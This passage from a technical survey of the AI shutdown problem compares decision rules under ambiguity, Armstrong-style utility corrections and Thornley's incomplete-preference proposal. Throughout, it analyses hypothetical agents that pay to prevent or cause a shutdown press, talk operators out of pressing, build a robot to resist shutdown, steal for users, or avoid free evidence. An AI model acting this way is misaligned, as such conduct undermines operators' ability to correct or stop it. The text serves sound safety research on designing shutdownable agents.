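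Rectangularity also depends on the order in which the agent learns things, and *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) warns that the term can mislead for this reason. A set that is rectangular for an agent that first learns whether the operators have pressed the button may not be rectangular for one that first learns whether a machine has failed. The designer therefore has to know what the agent will learn and when.

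### Smooth ambiguity

The worst-case rule ignores every model except the worst. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, propose a rule that uses them all. The agent gives each model a weight, calculates its expected utility under each, transforms the results with an increasing function φ, and averages them. Converting the average back into ordinary units of value gives

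V = φ⁻¹(Σ wᵢ φ(Eᵢ)),

where Eᵢ is the expected utility under model i and wᵢ is the model's weight. If φ is concave, meaning that it rises less steeply at higher values, the agent dislikes differences between models. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, derive the rule from axioms about preferences.

Let φ be the natural logarithm, and give even weights to one model in which an uninterrupted day is worth 4 and another in which it is worth 16. The value of the unpressed case is √(4 × 16) = 8. Shutdown is worth 0 under both models, so f is 8 and the corrected pressed case is worth exactly 8. If a fair coin decides between the two cases, the expected utility is 6 under one model and 12 under the other, and

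V = √(6 × 12) ≈ 8.49.

The smooth agent would give up as much as 0.49 for the coin toss, because bringing the two models closer together is enough to benefit it. The worst-case agent was neutral in this situation because it values a hedge only when there is an offsetting gain.

The problem doesn't depend on the logarithm. Let φ be any strictly concave function, let nᵢ and sᵢ be the two values under model i, and suppose that some constant f makes a certain press and no press equally good, with a common value v. For any q strictly between 0 and 1, concavity gives

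φ((1 − q)nᵢ + q(sᵢ + f)) ≥ (1 − q)φ(nᵢ) + qφ(sᵢ + f),

with strict inequality wherever nᵢ differs from sᵢ + f. The weighted average of the right-hand side over all models is φ(v). If the two cases differ under even one model with positive weight, the average of the left-hand side is greater than φ(v), so the agent prefers a random press to either certainty. A constant correction therefore makes the agent neutral only if nᵢ − sᵢ = f under every model that has positive weight.

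With this rule, N − S may not be the right amount to add. In the electricity example, again with even weights, N is 8 and S is √(0 × 12) = 0, so N − S is 8. Adding 8 makes the pressed case worth 8 or 20, which the agent values at √160, or about 12.6. Adding 4 would balance the two cases. A logarithmic agent becomes less averse to ambiguity as it becomes better off, so adding 8 to every outcome raises the agent's valuation of the pressed case by more than 8.

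The designer could let the correction vary with q. In the example where shutdown is always worth 0, a correction of about 7.09 keeps the agent's value at 8 when q is one half, and a correction of about 6.4 does so when q is close to zero. But the designer would then need the exact press probability for every action, which the original correction doesn't require.

Savochkin and colleagues fix an event and ask when a smooth agent, after learning whether the event happened, will both carry out its plans and ignore what it might have received otherwise. With a concave φ and some technical conditions, they find only three possibilities. In the first, every model gives the event probability 0 or 1, so the agent's doubt about the event lies in the weights on the models. In the second, there is no ambiguity about what follows, whether or not the event happens. In the third, φ is exponential and the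 agent's beliefs satisfy a further condition.

The possibility in which every model is certain about the event shows that the order of calculation matters. If the logarithmic agent averages over the press outside φ, its value with a fair coin is

exp(½ × ln 8 + ½ × ln 8) = 8,

so the toss gains it nothing. The models and the function are the same as before, but the agent now applies its caution to each case before it averages over the press.

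### Multiplier preferences

Hansen and Sargent proposed a rule for an agent that has a best guess at the true distribution but doesn't fully trust it. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, compares it to a game against an opponent who picks the distribution that is worst for the agent but pays more for distributions further from the best guess. If r is the best guess, the agent values a prospect X at

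V(X) = min over p of E_p[X] + θR(p‖r).

R is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, also called relative entropy, and θ measures the agent's trust in r. An agent with a very large θ behaves almost like an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. Strzalecki's proof relies on a standard formula for the minimum,

V(X) = −θ ln E_r[exp(−X/θ)].

Suppose that r covers both whether someone presses the button and how the day goes. Adding f to every outcome after a press multiplies each exponential there by exp(−f/θ), so

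exp(−V/θ)
= (1 − q)exp(−N/θ) + q exp(−(S + f)/θ)
= (1 − q)exp(−N/θ) + q exp(−N/θ)
= exp(−N/θ).

The value is N for every q, so the agent is exactly neutral.

With θ at 10 and even odds on cheap electricity, N is about 8.30 and f is 4. A coin toss leaves the value at 8.30. The opponent can distort the probability of each combination of press and price separately. The worst distribution makes expensive electricity 77 percent likely if nobody presses the button and cheap electricity 77 percent likely if somebody does. The rectangular set includes an extreme form of the same coincidence, with no penalty to the opponent. Here the opponent is penalized for it, so the agent's caution lowers the value less.

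The derivation works only if the agent also distrusts the press probability. Strzalecki shows that multiplier agents are more averse to uncertain events than to lotteries with known odds. If the button is controlled by a coin whose odds the agent trusts, the agent averages over the press first and applies its caution afterwards, which makes it a smooth agent with an exponential φ. It then gains 1.70 from the toss in the electricity example. Armstrong's advice to tie the mechanism to something like a quantum measurement would therefore remove the neutrality of a multiplier agent that trusts the odds.

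Strzalecki notes that when choices involve no lottery with known odds, a multiplier agent's choices look just like those of an expected-utility maximiser. Its caution then looks like ordinary risk aversion. The own-value correction works for a multiplier agent in exactly those situations, and fails once the agent treats known and unknown odds differently.

A fixed limit on relative entropy doesn't work as well as a penalty on it. Epstein and Schneider point out that the set of distributions within a given relative entropy of the best guess isn't rectangular. Suppose work is worth 4 or 16 with even odds, shutdown is worth 0, and the limit lets the opponent raise the chance of the 4 to 75 percent when no press is possible. N and f are then both 7. If a fair coin decides whether the button is pressed, the agent's value is only about 6.42, because the opponent can use its whole allowance on the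 unpressed case and also make that case more likely when work is worth 4. This agent would give up as much as 0.58 in value to have the press settled in advance, either way.

To model the fear of misspecification, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues extend the multiplier rule to several models. The agent calculates a multiplier value under each model and uses the lowest. If cheap and expensive electricity are two separate models, part of the hedging problem returns. The own-value correction is still 4, and with θ at 10 the coin toss raises the agent's value from 4 to 8.30. With θ at 1, which represents a much greater fear of misspecification, the value rises only to about 4.69. The gain disappears if the set of models is rectangular, because the agent can then find the worst model for each case separately.

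An agent of this kind ignores outcomes that all its models rule out, however much it fears misspecification, because the relative-entropy penalty is infinite for any distribution that gives those outcomes positive probability. A machine fault that appears in none of the agent's models therefore affects neither N nor the correction. If a model gives a press zero probability, the value of S is still missing, even when the agent fears that the model is misspecified.

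### Valuing each case separately

An own-value correction makes the agent neutral if its decision rule has three properties:

1. The value of each case depends only on what can happen in that case.
2. When both cases have the same value, the whole prospect has that value for every press probability.
3. Some correction makes the values of the two cases equal.

The designer can then choose that correction, and q disappears from the agent's value.

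This table shows how much each agent gains when a fair coin decides whether someone presses the button, compared with knowing the outcome in advance. In every row, the correction balances a guaranteed press against no press. Agents that need a best guess or weights on their models use even odds.

| Decision rule | Work worth 4 or 16, shutdown worth 0 | Electricity example |
|---|---|---|
| worst case, original set | 0 | 6 |
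| worst case, rectangular set | 0 | 0 |
| smooth, logarithmic | 0.49 | 2 |
| fixed entropy limit | −0.58 | 0 |
| multiplier, θ = 10, trusted coin | 0.41 | 1.70 |
| multiplier, θ = 10, distrusted press probability | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the rows for the original set and the fixed entropy limit show that an agent can pass one test of neutrality and fail another. Testing the agent only when a press is certain or ruled out would miss every failure in the table.

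A designer could impose the three properties by having the agent value each case first and then treat the two results as the payoffs of a simpler prospect. The logarithmic agent would then value each case, and any mixture of them, at 8. Savochkin and colleagues discuss a later version of the smooth rule that works this way, but they show that the combined procedure usually isn't a smooth rule for the day as a whole, so a designer who adopts it also changes how the agent weighs ambiguity in other decisions.

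Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, find limits on which rules can work like this over many periods. They consider agents that value plans step by step and also prefer any plan that has a higher total discounted utility in every state. They prove that adding a constant to every outcome must raise such an agent's value by exactly that constant. N − S is then the right amount to add, and logarithmic weighting is ruled out. If the agent also likes to hedge, its preferences must be variational, which means that it values a prospect at

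min over p of E_p[X] + c(p),

where c(p) is the opponent's cost of choosing the distribution p. The multiplier rule sets this cost to θR(p‖r). The worst-case rule makes it zero inside the set of priors and infinite outside.

The cost must also have the right structure. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2005), in *Dynamic Variational Preferences*, state a "no-gain condition", under which the opponent can't save by choosing one distribution now and switching to another after learning what happened. For worst-case agents, this condition is rectangularity. Relative entropy satisfies it because, leaving aside discounting, the cost of a distorted distribution splits into

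R(press) + αR(beliefs given a press) + (1 − α)R(beliefs given no press),

where α is the distorted press probability and R(press) is the cost of changing that probability from q to α. The opponent can find the worst belief in each case first, which gives S + f and N. Since these are equal, the opponent has no reason to pay for a change in the press probability.

The multiplier rule has this property for every event, whereas the designer of a rectangular set has to build the set around the button. Strzalecki proves that, among variational preferences and under mild conditions, only multiplier preferences (which include ordinary expected utility) satisfy Savage's sure-thing principle. Under that principle, if two options differ only when some event happens, the agent's ranking of them doesn't depend on what it would get if the event didn't happen. Gumen and Savochkin (2013), in *Dynamically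 stable preferences*, show that multiplier preferences are also the only variational preferences for which plans and later choices agree and the agent's preferences keep the same form after it learns something. A designer who wants a cautious agent but can't predict what it will learn before somebody presses the button therefore has a good reason to choose the multiplier rule.

The constant-difference condition makes every agent in the table neutral, whether or not it values each case separately. The designer can get the same result by calculating a separate correction within each model. In the electricity example, the correction would be 16 if electricity is cheap and −8 if it is expensive.

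## What if the agent cannot rank the options at all?

An agent that can't rank its options has no reason to tamper with its shutdown button, but it may also have no reason to leave the button alone. If vague beliefs are the reason it can't rank them, it may accept a loss to prevent or cause a press, and the vaguer the beliefs, the larger the loss it may accept. A designer can instead build the lack of ranking into the agent's values, which can make the agent neutral, but only with a further principle about accepting losses to change probabilities.

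### Ranking options only when every prior agrees

Under the unanimity rule, an agent ranks one option above another only if that option has higher expected utility under every distribution in its set of priors. Economists associate the rule with Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory*, which drops completeness, the assumption that an agent can compare any two options.

The unanimity rule doesn't settle what an agent should do when several options remain unranked. Peter Walley's criterion, maximality, rules out an option only if some other option beats it under every prior. Isaac Levi's criterion, E-admissibility, allows only options that are best under at least one prior. *Nonlinear desirability theory* (2022) explains both criteria this way, and *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for decision making with lower previsions* (2019) notes that every E-admissible option is also maximal. Both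 criteria are general rules of choice, and the button figures below come from applying them to the factory.

Take the factory with the new product, where an uninterrupted day is worth n, somewhere between 4 and 16, shutdown is worth 0 and the correction is fixed at 10. If the agent leaves the button alone, there is an even chance of a press, and it expects (n + 10)/2. If it pays k to make a press impossible, it expects n − k. Prevention therefore changes its prospects by

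(n − 10)/2 − k,

which runs from −k − 3 to −k + 3. Every prior counts against prevention only if k exceeds 3. If the agent were certain that n is 10, the change would be −k, and any positive cost would be enough.

Guaranteeing a press is worth 10 − k under every prior, and the same limit of 3 applies. The table compares each kind of tampering with leaving the button alone. It includes interval dominance, a looser rule that rejects an option only if its best expected value is below another option's worst.

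| Rule | Preventing a press | Causing a press |
|---|---|---|
| one belief, n = 10 | rejected at any positive cost | rejected at any positive cost |
| worst case | rejected at any cost | chosen if it costs less than 3 |
| maximality or E-admissibility | allowed if it costs less than 3 | allowed if it costs less than 3 |
| interval dominance | allowed if it costs less than 9 | allowed if it costs less than 3 |

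Unlike the worst-case rule, the unanimity rule never forces this agent to tamper, but an agent that picks at random among the allowed options will sometimes do so. Changing the correction f wouldn't help. With f at 16, the agent would refuse to prevent a press if doing so involved any loss, but it could accept a loss of up to 6 to cause one. For any f between 4 and 16, the largest losses it could accept to prevent a press and to cause one add up to 6. Both limits are zero only when n − s equals f under every prior, which is the constant-difference condition.

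Maximality and E-admissibility differ when a working button needs upkeep. Suppose upkeep uses 1 unit a day, and the agent could instead jam the button up or down without using any.

| Option | n = 4 | n = 10 | n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| maintain the button | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| jam it up, so that no press gets through | 4 | 10 | 16 |
| jam it down, so that the agent shuts down | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Maintaining the button is never the best option, so E-admissibility rules it out and leaves only the two ways of jamming. Maximality allows maintenance, because neither way of jamming is better than maintenance for every n. But if the agent can toss a fair coin to decide whether to jam the button up or down, the toss is worth 1 more than maintenance for every n, so maximality rules out maintenance too.

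### Keeping the status quo

Bewley adds an inertia assumption, under which the agent gives up the status quo only for an alternative it prefers. If the status quo is a working button that the operators control, the factory agent leaves the button alone, even when tampering itself would lose it nothing. Preventing a press would lose 3 if n is 4, and causing one would lose 3 if n is 16, so neither change is better than the status quo under every prior.

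The inertia that comes from vague beliefs also makes the button safer when tampering would bring a benefit. An exactly indifferent agent would disable its button for any gain, but the agent with inertia would need a gain of more than 3, enough to cover its loss under the least favourable prior.

But someone has to decide what the status quo is, and some sets of options have no obvious one, as Thornley (2025) points out in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*. Suppose a storm jams the factory's button so that no press gets through. If the agent treats the jammed button as the status quo, it won't repair it even for free, because the repair would lose 3 if n is 16. Yet the 2015 list of requirements, as restated in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, includes a tendency to repair safety measures that break. The designer could define the status quo as a working button, whatever the agent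 finds, but would then have to decide how much the agent should give up to restore it. Shutting down after a press is also a change, so inertia could keep the agent running unless the shutdown goal favours stopping under every prior.

Inertia prevents one kind of loss over a sequence of choices. Without it, the unanimity rule would let the agent lose 1 by disabling the button and 1 more by restoring it, leaving it 2 worse off under every prior. With inertia, every change the agent makes is an improvement under every prior, so no series of them can make it worse off under any prior. The agent also can't get round inertia by tampering in small steps. Each step must bring a gain of more than 6 times the change in q, so the total gain must still exceed 3.

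A plan with two steps can still go wrong. Suppose the agent can rewire the factory in the morning, before anyone would have reason to press the button. The first step disconnects the button and gains 1, and the second reconnects it and gains another 1. The whole job is worth 2 under every prior, so the agent starts it. After the first step, the status quo is a disconnected button. Reconnecting it would now change the agent's prospects by (10 − n)/2 + 1. If n is 16, this is −2, so the agent stops halfway and leaves the button disconnected.

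An agent that makes a plan and sticks to it would carry out the second step. Philosophers call this resolute choice, and Thornley relies on it to answer a related worry, that agents with unranked options will complete their rankings to avoid paying for things they could have had for free. Some philosophers consider resolute choice irrational because it lets past events affect present preferences. Thornley replies that a designer needs to know only whether an agent can choose this way. That seems right, but the agent then has to carry out the second step because it planned to, which inertia alone doesn't require.

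The worst-case rule has no clear advantage in sequential decisions either. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) reports that Teddy Seidenfeld compared it with E-admissibility and argued for E-admissibility in such decisions.

### Gaps in beliefs and gaps in values

The factory agent can lose the protection of inertia as it learns. Suppose three months of sales narrow the range for n to between 13 and 15. If the correction is still 10, preventing a press is worth between 1.5 and 2.5 more than leaving the button alone, before subtracting the cost of prevention. The agent will pay up to 1.5 to prevent a press, and inertia no longer stops it because every prior favours prevention.

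*Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) distinguishes this "indecisiveness in beliefs", where an agent has one utility function and several priors, from "indecisiveness in tastes", where it has one prior and several utility functions. An agent that is indecisive in its tastes ranks one option above another only if all its utility functions agree. More evidence about the factory can't settle a conflict between utility functions.

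A preferential gap can have limits. In Thornley's example, a customer has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, even when chocolate chips make the mint better, but would choose pistachio if the mint contained raisins. The gap created by the factory agent's beliefs also closes once tampering costs more than 3. Thornley proposes a gap between shutdown at different times that no improvement or worsening of either option can close.

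People's preferences may also be incomplete. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* considers a person who is forced, as part of a training procedure, to choose between two answers they can't compare. The person may choose differently on different days, and a machine that learns from those choices would model them as irrational. The paper therefore argues that the machine should allow for incomplete preferences in people.

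### Thornley's theorems

The case for building gaps into an agent's values rests on three theorems from Thornley's 2024 paper, which together use eight premises. The theorems concern lotteries over trajectories, where a trajectory is roughly one possible life of the agent.

| Premise | What it requires | Theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | a preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on the other options available | 1, 2, 3 |
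| Transitivity | an agent that ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, ranks X at least as high as Z | 1, 2, 3 |
| Completeness | there are no preferential gaps | 2, 3 |
| Backward Induction | the agent predicts its next choice and uses the prediction to value its present actions | 1 |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | the agent doesn't care about the attempt itself, only about what follows | 1 |
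| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | moving probability between lotteries the agent is indifferent between makes no difference to it | 1 |
| Better Chances | an agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise | 1 |
| Pareto Indifference | the agent is indifferent between trajectories with the same utility at each step and the same time of shutdown | 3 |

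The first theorem applies when the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one, and its action affects only the chance of a press. The agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what happens without one, and will reliably try to cause a press if it prefers what happens after one.

The second theorem shows that a useful agent will usually have such a preference. If an agent with complete preferences has no preference between X and Y, then it prefers Z to Y whenever it prefers Z to X. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short or a long life, and prefers more facts to fewer in lives of equal length. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, and the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of them.

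The third theorem adds patience, a willingness to give up something now for more later. Suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and an extra step without discoveries makes no difference to it. It will then give up the 50 facts to prevent shutdown at the second step. A more patient agent will give up more to prevent or cause a later shutdown.

An agent can avoid these results only by violating a premise. Thornley notes that a correction like Armstrong's violates Option Set Independence, while his own proposal gives up Completeness. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* derives versions of the first two theorems by assuming that a person's preferences about the shutdown instruction and about the task are independent. Its solution is to give shutdown strict priority.

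David Thorstad, in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, questions Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. He argues that an agent that respects human preferences would be averse to defying a request to shut down, much as his dog will drop something it would rather eat when told to. Thornley doubts that training can instill this aversion, since an agent may learn to avoid only the kinds of manipulation it encountered in training, or may find a gain large enough to outweigh the aversion.

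### Preferences only between lives of equal length

Thornley proposes training an agent that has many preferences between trajectories of the same length, meaning the time before shutdown, but none between trajectories of different lengths. He defines preference by behaviour, so the agent reliably picks the better of two equally long trajectories but chooses at random between a short one and a long one.

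Thornley argues that a competent agent never assigns zero probability to any trajectory length, because no later evidence could then raise that probability. Every real option therefore has some chance of leading to each length. He extends the proposal so that the agent can have preferences between such options, which means it doesn't have to choose at random whether to resist shutdown.

The gap doesn't by itself rule out tampering. Suppose the factory agent has no correction term, an uninterrupted day is worth 10 and a press leaves it with 0. Talking to the operators lowers the chance of a press from 50 to 10 percent, but also lowers the value of an uninterrupted day to 9. We can model the gap as indecisiveness in tastes by giving the agent many utility functions that agree about days of equal length but add a different amount L to the longer day. Leaving the operators alone is then worth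 5 + 0.5L, and talking to them is worth 8.1 + 0.9L, so talking is better only if L is above −7.75. If some of the agent's functions have L above −7.75 and others have it below, the agent has no preference, so it may talk to the operators.

Thornley therefore adds a principle called *If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts*. He imagines an ice cream shop where a wheel chooses the flavour. A customer who has no preference between the flavours won't bribe the server to make one more likely. More precisely, suppose an agent has no preference between the possible results of one option, and a second option differs only by changing their probabilities and making at least one result worse. The agent then prefers the first option, provided every result has a probability above zero under both options.

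Under the principle, the factory agent reliably leaves the operators alone. If nobody presses the button, talking to them leaves the agent with 9 instead of 10, and if somebody does, it gets 0 whether or not it talked. Thornley calls this property neutrality. An ordinary maximiser would talk to the operators, because doing so raises its expected value from 5 to 8.1.

Ambiguity about n doesn't change the result. Talking makes an uninterrupted day worth 1 less whether that day is worth 4 or 16, so the agent needs no reference belief and no correction.

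In principle, the same rule could stop the agent with vague beliefs and a correction of 10 from accepting a loss to change q. But that agent would prefer leaving the button alone even though some of its priors favour tampering, and the unanimity rule forbids such a preference. The first rule would also stop applying once evidence gave the agent a preference between the pressed and unpressed cases.

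Beliefs still matter when tampering changes what the agent would infer from survival. Suppose the agent thinks that if it talked to the operators and nobody pressed the button, that would show it was persuasive enough to make the day worth 14. Talking itself lowers the value of the unpressed case to 13, which is still more than the 10 it gets by leaving them alone, so neutrality no longer rules out talking. Thornley expects such cases to be minor. Surviving without resistance would suggest that people are willing to let the agent work, which is also good news for its goals. Surviving after slight resistance would be stronger evidence of power than surviving after a major effort, so the agent would resist only a little. These effects should also shrink as the agent becomes surer of its abilities.

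Neutrality also doesn't prevent accidents like the cut circuit. Thornley proposes having several independent ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by chance.

To make these agents useful, Thornley derives a stronger property called Neutrality+. For each option, the agent adds up the expected utilities given each possible length, ignoring how likely the option makes each length. In his example, one investment adds $1 to a user's account at once, and another adds $3 a step later if the agent is still running. Over the two lengths, the first investment totals 1 + 1 = 2 and the second totals 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent chooses the second.

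This agent acts as if it can't change the chance that someone presses its button, so what happens after a press still counts. The agent with the 2015 correction instead acts as if nobody will press its button. In the machinery example, if the agent's values cover the damage after shutdown, software that halts on command scores 9.99 + 0 and software that ignores the command scores 10 − 1,000, so the agent writes the software that halts.

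Agents that cannot rank the options can still manage the news. In one of Thornley's cases, an agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if a coin lands heads. The agent builds the robot because doing so raises its expected utility given a late shutdown from 2.5 to 3.33 and leaves its expected utility given an early one unchanged. It would not build the robot if doing so cost $1. Thornley expects such commitments to be costly, and the cheapest ones to be easy for people to notice.

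### Lost performance

Thorstad objects that ignoring the chance of shutdown makes these agents perform badly. He compares them to a tax-dodger who reasons that keeping the money is better whether or not he goes to jail. The tax-dodger overlooks that paying makes jail less likely.

Thorstad's main example is a grid with two coins, where a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that extends it by three. A standard agent learns to extend the game and collect both coins. An agent with same-length preferences, like those that Cullen and colleagues trained in 2026, chooses at random between the short and long games. By Cullen and colleagues' measure, it is still fully useful, because the measure compares the coins the agent collects with the most it could have collected in a game of the same length. A designer could add any number of coins that the agent can reach only in the longer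 game, and it would still play the short game half the time. Thorstad acknowledges that Cullen and colleagues know their measure differs from ordinary usefulness.

Thornley's discussion of a similar puzzle helps distinguish this agent from the tax-dodger. The tax-dodger would rather pay and stay free than keep the money and go to jail. An agent with same-length preferences does not prefer a long life to a short one, so it makes no mistake by its own values. This answers the objection that the agent reasons badly, but the user who wanted the coins still loses them.

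In the grid, the agent chooses randomly between two games whose lengths it can fix. In deployment, Thornley expects every option to leave some chance of every length. The agent would then choose reliably, but it could still be reckless. He gives a case where honest work earns a user $1 now and theft earns $2. The agent will earn another $100 if it keeps running, and the chance of that is 99 percent after honest work and 1 percent after theft. Work is worth about $100 on average and theft about $3, but the neutral agent steals, because theft pays $1 more whether or not it keeps running.

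Thornley accepts this as a drawback. He replies that any agent that isn't fully aligned will sometimes do things people dislike, and that this agent at least lets them shut it down and retrain it. If retraining lowers the value of stealing from 2 to 0, the agent works honestly.

The loss is also smaller than the comparison with mortality suggests. Length is only the time until a shutdown signal, so the agent still has reason to avoid other kinds of harm. For example, a rubbish-collecting robot will wait for a gap in the traffic if crossing immediately gives it a 50% chance of a crash.

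Thorstad thinks that whether the remaining loss is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown in catastrophic situations, and he finds the existing arguments for expecting such resistance incomplete. A designer who thinks resistance is likely could reasonably accept some recklessness from an agent that people can retrain. But retraining comes after the first theft, so it offers little protection against irreversible harm.

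### Small chances of surviving a shutdown command

Rubi Hudson, in *Corrigibility Transformation*, also expects such an agent to perform worse. He adds that it falls short of accepting correction because it treats persisting through a shutdown command as guaranteed even when the chance is very small.

The factory example shows what could go wrong. Suppose the operators have pressed the button, and the agent thinks the shutdown has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. The agent has time either to park the machines safely or to load the next batch.

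| Last action | Value if shutdown works | Value if shutdown fails | Expected value | Neutrality+ total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| park the machines | 2 | 0 | 1.998 | 2 |
| load the next batch | 0 | 5 | 0.005 | 5 |

The agent loads the batch. It isn't trying to avoid shutdown, but it uses its last minute to prepare for a future that almost certainly won't happen. If loading the batch also locked the machine controls, the agent could obstruct the shutdown by accident.

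Thornley's formula allows a partial answer. The designer can rescale the utilities attached to each length of life so that the agent acts as if the lengths had any chosen probabilities. Counting the longer life at a thousandth of its value would make the agent park the machines. But the scaling depends only on the length of the life, so the agent would discount the longer life just as heavily when nobody had given a command, and would neglect work whose benefits come later. The designer could instead train the agent to place no value on anything it produces after a command. It would then have no reason to load the batch, provided it had learned to recognise a command.

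## What happens when beliefs change before the button is pressed?

A message can make an agent with vague beliefs care about its shutdown button, even if it contains nothing the agent can use. If the designers recalculate the correction afterwards, the agent is neutral again. But an agent that expects this may give up some of its output to keep the message from arriving. An agent with a single probability distribution doesn't have this problem, as long as its correction is updated whenever its beliefs change.

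### When every signal makes a belief vaguer

An agent with one probability distribution updates by conditioning, keeping only the outcomes that fit its evidence and rescaling their probabilities. The usual rule for a set of priors is to condition each one separately. In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2016) call this generalised conditioning.

Evidence often narrows the agent's range of probabilities, as a few months of sales figures might. But it can also widen the range, and when every possible signal would do so, this is called dilation. Wasserman and Seidenfeld worked out in 1993 which sets of probabilities are prone to it, and their 1994 paper, *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, describes it as a "uniform loss of precision by conditioning".

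Suppose a customer will toss a fair coin to decide whether to buy the factory's output. An uninterrupted day is worth 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, and shutdown is worth 0. So n is 5, s is 0 and f is 5. A second coin, tossed independently, has an unknown bias. Before the agent sees either coin, it learns from a signal whether they match.

Let b be the chance that the second coin lands heads, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Then

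P(match) = ½b + ½(1 − b) = ½
P(first coin heads, given a match) = ½b / ½ = b
P(first coin heads, given no match) = ½(1 − b) / ½ = 1 − b.

The chance of heads was exactly one half. After either signal it can be anything from 0 to 1.

| | No signal | Coins match | Coins differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| chance of heads | 1/2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| worst-case value of an uninterrupted day | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| agent's value if f stays at 5 | 5 | 5q | 5q |
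| recalculated f | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| agent's value with recalculated f | 5 | 0 | 0 |

If the correction stays at 5, the worst-case agent seeks shutdown after either signal, and would give up as much as 5 in value to turn no press into a certain one. Suppose the chance of a press is one half, and the agent can raise it to 90 percent by provoking the operators, which lowers the value of an uninterrupted day by 1. Before the signal, provoking them is worth 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.9, and leaving them alone is worth 5. After either signal, provoking them is worth 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 5 = 4.4, and leaving them alone is worth 2.5. The agent changes its mind in a way it could have predicted, which economists call dynamic inconsistency.

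Recalculating f removes the incentive to provoke anyone, but the agent's value is now 0 after either signal, compared with 5 if no signal comes. An agent that judges a future situation by the value it will assign once there would therefore give up to 5 units of value in advance to avoid receiving a signal.

An untested adviser has the same effect as the second coin. Let b be the chance that the adviser reports the first coin correctly. The chance that the first coin landed heads is then b if the adviser reports heads and 1 − b if the adviser reports tails. An agent that knows nothing about an overseer's reliability could therefore become less certain whatever the overseer reports.

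### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an expected-utility maximiser never does worse, on average, by looking at free evidence before it chooses. Suppose the evidence will show which of several possibilities k holds, and write E(A | k) for the expected utility of action A given k. Then

Σ P(k) × max E(A | k) ≥ max Σ P(k) × E(A | k),

where each maximum is over the available actions. The left side is the value of learning first and then picking the best action for each k. The right side is the value of picking one action for every k.

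Bradley and Steele illustrate this with two urns, one holding ten black marbles and the other ten white. A fair coin picks the urn, and a bet on black wins 3 or loses 1. If the agent doesn't know which urn was picked, it takes the bet, with an expected gain of 1. If it can find out before deciding, it bets only when the urn holds black marbles, which raises its expected gain to 1.5.

The theorem assumes that the agent has a single probability distribution, maximises expected utility and updates by conditioning. The agent must also be certain that it will update this way, since Neth (2023) argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that an agent without that certainty can be rationally required to refuse free information. Information is free if it leaves the available actions and the value of their outcomes unchanged. Learning who the murderer is before reading a detective novel isn't free,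 because it spoils the novel.

The agent must also know what its evidence is. In *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, Ye recounts a case in which a clock's hand points to 1, 2, 3 or 4, and a glance from far away rules out only the opposite position. If the hand points to 2, the viewer can tell only that it points to 1, 2 or 3, and so thinks an odd number is twice as likely as an even one. Wherever the hand points, the viewer thinks the wrong kind of number, odd or even, is twice as likely. Suppose the viewer is offered a bet on odd and a bet on even, each of which wins 0.4 or loses 0.6. A viewer who looks first always picks the losing bet, while one who doesn't look declines both and loses nothing.

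Under these assumptions, an agent with precise beliefs and the 2015 correction has no reason to avoid free evidence if the evidence is independent of whether anyone presses the button. The agent chooses by n, and Good's theorem applies to n as it does to any expected value. This still holds when f is recalculated. If the agent will learn how the customer's coin landed, f will become 10 or 0 with equal chances, so in advance a press is still worth 5. But evidence that would only help the agent shut down safely is worth nothing to it, because the correction cancels the shutdown value. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent will tolerate a press, because a press changes which utility function applies and so isn't free evidence.

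### How the theorem fails for vague beliefs

Bradley and Steele change the urns so that each holds ten marbles, drawn from ten black and ten white in an unknown split. The chance of black is one half before the agent learns which urn the coin picked, and could be anything from 0 to 1 afterwards. A worst-case agent that learns the urn refuses the bet, because its expected value could be as low as −1. If the agent doesn't learn the urn, it takes the bet and expects 1, so it would pay any amount below 1 to avoid finding out. Bradley and Steele credit earlier examples of this kind to Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2008) and to Grünwald and Halpern.

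Yet an agent with any one prior from the set would prefer to learn. Bradley and Steele explain the conflict by comparing the set to a committee. Mrs Black is sure that the black marbles are all in the first urn, and Mr White is sure that they are all in the second. Either would want to learn which urn it is if they could then decide alone. But the committee follows the worst-case rule and will refuse the bet once it learns the urn, whichever it is, so both members prefer to bet without learning.

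This can happen under rules other than the worst-case rule. Suppose an agent can rank all its options, but reverses its ranking of two prospects when each is mixed with the same third one. Bradley and Steele show that if such an agent foresees its own later choices, it will pay to avoid free evidence in at least one situation.

An agent does better if it follows the unanimity rule and uses maximality to settle which options it may choose. Mrs Black can't predict how the committee will settle its later disagreements, so learning might be worth −0.5, 0, 1 or 1.5 to her. She can't say whether that is better than paying a little to bet in ignorance. The agent may therefore listen or pay not to. Bradley and Steele prove that this rule always permits listening to free evidence, because whatever a prior recommends after the evidence is still among the permitted choices. They think no plausible rule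 for vague beliefs can do better. An agent with Bewley's inertia would do slightly better in practice if its status quo is to listen, since it would never pay to avoid listening.

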